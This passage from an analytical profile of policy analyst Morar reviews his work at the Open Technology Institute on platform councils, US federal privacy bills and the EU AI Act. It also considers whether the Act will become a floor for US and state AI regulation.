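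Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University in New York, starts from that problem in her chapter of Kettemann and Schulz's volume. Before about 2016, platform employees informally sought advice from groups such as the Anti-Defamation League because the groups had expertise they lacked. Public controversy then gave companies a reason to set up formal councils, which might repair their reputations and keep regulators away. By 2023 both hopes had faded. The EU had passed the DSA anyway, and technology companies were cutting costs. Klonick concludes that companies will quickly drop councils that earn them nothing, and that a legal mandate is probably the only way to keep them. Twitter disbanded its Trust and Safety Council after a change of owner, which supports her case.

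Morar worries that a council could survive without power, while Klonick worries that it might not survive. A mandate would settle his question of why a company would ever agree to a council, but it wouldn't guarantee the enforcement he wants, because a legislature can require a council and give it nothing to do. It would also bring the state closer to decisions about speech. Klonick accepts a mandate despite that danger, and would have the law promote fair process, participation and transparency without dictating what people may say. Morar doesn't discuss a mandate, although it is the most direct answer to his hardest question. Given the wariness of platform legislation he showed at Brookings, he may have had doubts about one.

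Luca Belli, who directs the FGV centre in Rio where Morar was a visiting professor, goes further than either of them. He argues in the same volume that legislators should design councils themselves, because companies could use voluntary ones to postpone regulation. He cites a Chinese data protection law that already requires large platforms to set up supervision boards with outside members. Germany has a milder mandate. Its law implementing the DSA provides for a council to advise the national regulator, which would give the council the legal basis Klonick wants but no power of its own over a platform.

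## Privacy and AI regulation at the Open Technology Institute

Morar was at OTI by the time his chapter on platform councils came out, and he also worked there on privacy and AI law. The Open Technology Institute (2025) says its mission is equitable access to digital technology for every community, and it also campaigns for privacy and against the social harms of digital systems. OTI's *Driving Digital Equity* (2024) covers work on security, affordable internet access and AI, and dates OTI's AI research to 2021.

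New America gives no dates for Morar's OTI positions, so it's unclear exactly when he joined as a policy fellow. He was a senior policy analyst by November 2023, when he moderated an OTI event on privacy and AI.

### A privacy law first

The Open Technology Institute's *The Intersection of Federal Privacy Legislation & AI Governance* announced an event for 15 November, about two weeks after President Biden's executive order on AI. The keynote speaker was Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The panelists came from R Street and three advocacy groups: Public Knowledge, Access Now and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. They were to discuss how a federal privacy law could prevent harms from misuse of the data behind AI systems.

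The US has no general federal privacy law. The closest it has come is the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), which McMorris Rodgers steered through her committee in 2022 by 53 votes to 2. The bill then stalled in the House because California Democrats worried that it would override their state's privacy law (Hendrix and Lennett, 2024, *Experts Provide Early Analysis of the American Privacy Rights Act*).

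The link between privacy and AI is clearest in the ADPPA's data minimisation rule. Under the bill, a company could use personal data only as far as was reasonably necessary to provide what the user had asked for, or for a purpose listed in the bill. Suppose a running app records users' locations to map their routes, and the company later wants to use those records to train a model that predicts which users will fall ill, then sell the predictions to insurers. Mapping the routes would be allowed, but selling health predictions almost certainly wouldn't. Users wouldn't have to discover the model or prove that it was unfair, because the company would have broken the law by training it on their data.

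The ADPPA also had rules about algorithms. Kerry (2023), in *How privacy legislation can help address AI*, argued that the bill's provisions on algorithmic accountability and fairness could serve as a baseline for AI regulation. New America's *What Should U.S. Policymakers Know about the AI Act (So Far)?* (2023), a December blog post from OTI, called the bill's failure a missed opportunity to establish "a useful foundation for AI governance". Morar almost certainly wrote the post, because a list of the programme's recent work in Open Technology Institute's *Advocating for Stronger Policy Protections against Online Harassment* credits him with an explainer on the same topics: the AI Act's timeline, context and implications for US policymakers.

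By April 2024 he was making the stronger claim that a privacy law is "necessary" for governing AI. A vice president of the Center for Democracy and Technology used the same word in testimony quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying*.

"Useful" is easy to defend, but whether "necessary" is right depends on the harm. "Necessary" is plausible for systems that make decisions about individuals from their records, such as those that rank job applicants or set insurance prices. It is much less plausible for an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers, because the attack does the same damage even if the developer had every right to the training data. Morar doesn't distinguish between these kinds of harm.

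### The American Privacy Rights Act

In April 2024, McMorris Rodgers and Senator Maria Cantwell released a draft of the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA), another attempt at a federal privacy law. Cantwell had opposed the ADPPA because she thought its enforcement was weak. Morar gave OTI's response the next day in *OTI Welcomes the New Comprehensive Federal Privacy Bill* (2024). He was pleased that the draft kept the main elements of the ADPPA, including data minimisation, civil rights protections and individuals' right to sue. He also noted that it had stronger provisions on overriding state law and left out the earlier bill's protections for children.

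Three days later he wrote a more personal comment for Hendrix and Lennett's collection of expert reactions. He had argued for the ADPPA at every public event he had spoken at since the summer of 2022. He considered APRA a negotiated compromise, like the ADPPA, and thought its supporters should accept that while pushing for improvements. He warned that there wouldn't be many more chances and that "we should not waste a second one".

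Other contributors were less willing to compromise. Emily Peterson-Cassin of Demand Progress, an advocacy group, objected that the draft limited how far states could go to protect their residents when it should have set a minimum. IAPP's *Stakeholders react to draft American Privacy Rights Act* reports that the head of California's privacy regulator was also disappointed with how the draft treated state law. Almost any federal bill would benefit people in states with no privacy law, but Californians could lose protection and then have to wait for Congress to restore it.

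Two of the objections are particularly relevant to Morar's argument about AI because they concern data minimisation. Alan Butler and Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) pointed out that individuals couldn't sue over breaches of the minimisation rules, so the runner would have to hope that a federal or state official took up her case. Jordan Francis of the Future of Privacy Forum observed that APRA replaced the ADPPA's "strictly necessary" test for sensitive data with consent requirements, and most people agree to whatever an app asks.

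Morar wanted "thoughtful modifications" but didn't say which ones, or how weak the bill could become before he would oppose it. His patience is understandable, because holding out for a better bill risked getting none. Congress passed neither the ADPPA nor APRA, so advocates of a stronger federal law were left with the state laws that APRA would have overridden.

### The EU AI Act

Morar's most detailed work on AI is the Tech Policy Press article *On the AI Act's Passage and Lessons for US Policymakers*. In it, he explained the EU's new law to an American audience in February 2024, a few weeks before the European Parliament adopted it by 523 votes to 46.

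The Act sorts most AI systems by how risky their use is. A spam filter poses minimal risk, so its maker has no special duties. The provider of a customer service chatbot has to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, and the makers of deepfakes have to disclose that AI produced them. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk, so its provider has to manage risks and data quality, keep technical documentation and let the employer oversee the system. Many systems for education, policing, migration and essential services are also high-risk. The Act bans some uses, such as social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images for facial recognition databases.

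If a hiring tool only performs a narrow procedural task, such as putting applications in date order, the provider can keep it out of the high-risk category by documenting why it isn't high-risk before selling it. The provider makes that judgement itself and may be fined if it is wrong.

The European Commission designed this approach in 2021 for products with a known use. It doesn't suit the kind of model behind ChatGPT, which people can use for almost anything, so the EU added separate duties for providers of general-purpose models. These providers must give technical documentation to the authorities and to companies that build on their models, comply with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Free and open models are exempt from the documentation duty unless they pose "systemic risk".

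The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as a multiplication). Engineers estimate the total for a language model by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × 10^24 operations, below the threshold. Doubling the training data raises the total to 1.2 × 10^25, above the threshold.

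A provider whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can also decide on its own that a model poses one. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and meet cybersecurity requirements.

Until European standards exist, companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice. Model providers and national authorities write the code through the Commission's new AI Office, with support from civil society and academics. This falls short of the equal participation that Morar and Riley wanted for content moderation, but Morar reports it without comment. The December post raised a related concern that civil society will need enough people and expertise to take part in technical work as more decisions move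 to standards bodies. NCUC had much the same problem finding volunteers.

Morar explains what triggers the systemic-risk duties but doesn't say which risks worry him. His public work on AI is about regulation, and he doesn't appear to have taken a position on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) or on whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

### Exceptions for biometric surveillance

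Morar's sharpest criticism of the Act concerns real-time remote biometric identification, such as a street camera whose software compares the faces of passers-by with a police database. The Act prohibits this but lets the authorities use it to search for missing people, prevent a terrorist attack or another threat to life, and identify suspects in serious crimes. They must show that not using it would cause more harm, register the system, and get approval in advance from a judge or an independent authority. In urgent cases they can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours.

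Morar called these exceptions "incredibly wide", even with the conditions. The rule for urgent cases gives his criticism some support. If the police scan a railway station in the morning and a judge refuses permission that evening, the cameras have already checked everyone who passed through. But the Act allows late approval only in emergencies, such as a child's kidnapping, when the police can't wait for a hearing. How wide the exception is depends largely on how readily they can call a case urgent.

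Laura Lazaro Cabrera, of the Center for Democracy and Technology's European office, shared his concern. She and Morar were on the panel for the Open Technology Institute's *The EU AI Act* on 27 February 2024. According to Government Technology's *Europe's AI Act Adopted*, she welcomed the Act's prohibitions but warned that the exceptions could undermine them. Parliament had wanted a total ban.

### Six lessons for US lawmakers

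Morar ends his article with six lessons. Five are recommendations:

- Pass a federal privacy law such as the ADPPA. The EU could build the AI Act on top of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the US has no equivalent.
- Keep the legal definition of AI close to the one used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), so that companies know whether they fall under the rules on both sides of the Atlantic.
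- Consider banning some uses of AI, particularly those that would violate fundamental rights.
- Fund enforcement, either by expanding the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or by creating a new agency.
- Recognise that general-purpose models raise different concerns from other AI.

The sixth is a forecast that the AI Act may become the floor for any comprehensive US bill.

The privacy law was clearly his priority, and at the panel he called it "the first thing that the U.S. can and should do". The advice on definitions is less controversial. Gabriele Mazzini, a lead author of the Commission's proposal, told the same audience that the EU had deliberately aimed for international agreement on definitions.

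Morar warned that if the US passed a similar law without at least the EU's prohibitions, the balance of power could shift further towards police and intelligence agencies. This needed more explanation than he gave, since a law that ignored police cameras would seem to leave the police with the powers they already had. He may have feared that a federal law would override local bans on facial recognition, or make uses it didn't mention look acceptable. He also wanted lawmakers to consider how national security exceptions would affect transfers of personal data from the EU to the US, which he thought still had an uncertain legal basis.

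His point about funding follows from his earlier view that a platform council needs enforcement, but here he also says who should enforce the rules and that Congress must pay for it. Melinda Sebastian of the research institute Data & Society noted in Hendrix and Lennett's collection that the APRA draft gave the FTC a new bureau without explaining where the money would come from.

### The forecast of a European floor

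Morar's forecast relies on the Brussels effect, in which companies outside the EU follow EU rules everywhere because that's easier than maintaining separate products. The AI Act applies to American companies if people in the EU use their systems. If those companies were complying anyway, US lawmakers could start from the same requirements at little extra cost to industry.

In the article, Morar wrote only that the Act "may" become the floor for a comprehensive bill. According to Government Technology, he predicted on the panel that it would become the floor for US regulations, but this is a reporter's paraphrase and may have left out a qualification. The article is therefore the better guide to what he thought.

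The cautious version remains untested because the US has had no comprehensive law to compare with the Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (June 2025) found that Congress had enacted no broad authority to regulate AI. Congress doesn't appear to have enacted any since, or to have passed a comprehensive privacy law.

The bolder version has done badly in Washington. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *United States Federal Authorities*, and signed an order in December to combat state regulation of AI. EPIC's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* reports that the December order told the FTC to draft a policy on when state laws that require changes to an AI system's "truthful outputs" might be unfair and deceptive. The administration wants fewer state rules, so it is unlikely to adopt European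 rules as a minimum.

State laws offer Morar more support. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes three laws on the developers of the most advanced models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. It will also require annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

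These requirements resemble the EU's duties for models with systemic risk, and the Illinois audits may be stricter. But a floor would have to include the rest of the Act, and these three laws don't reproduce its risk tiers or bans. The resemblance also doesn't prove European influence, because legislators could have taken the same ideas from safety policies that AI companies had already published voluntarily.

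In *Empires of Exceptionalism*, Lee-Makiyama and Lozano Rodriguez (2024) took nearly the opposite view to Morar's. They argued that the Act reflects needs unique to the EU and can't be translated to other jurisdictions, using an earlier California bill, SB 1047, as an illustration. The later state laws suggest that this was too strong, since at least some of the Act's ideas about advanced models work as American law, whether or not legislators took them from the Act.

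The EU has meanwhile weakened the mechanism behind the forecast. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Companies have less reason to redesign a hiring tool worldwide when the European deadline is still a year or more away. The Brussels effect is more plausible for general-purpose models, because the Commission has been able to fine their providers since August 2026.

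Congress could remove even this partial floor by overriding state AI laws. Many such proposals would spare "generally applicable" laws, meaning those that don't single out AI. LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* concludes that SB 53 probably wouldn't qualify, because its requirements apply specifically to AI companies.

We can't tell from this whether Morar's recommendations were good. Congress's failure to pass a privacy law suggests he was too optimistic about getting one, but he could reasonably reply that the case for such a law is as strong as it was in 2022.

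### Departure from OTI

Morar has since left OTI. According to a copy of his Bluesky profile saved in December 2025, he works at an unnamed "big corporation" after a decade or more in civil society. He doesn't appear to have announced the move elsewhere. He was still speaking for OTI in May 2024, when he opposed the proposal to end Section 230, so he probably left between then and December 2025. His New America staff page and Tech Policy Press author page still list his OTI title, but neither is reliable evidence of where he works now.
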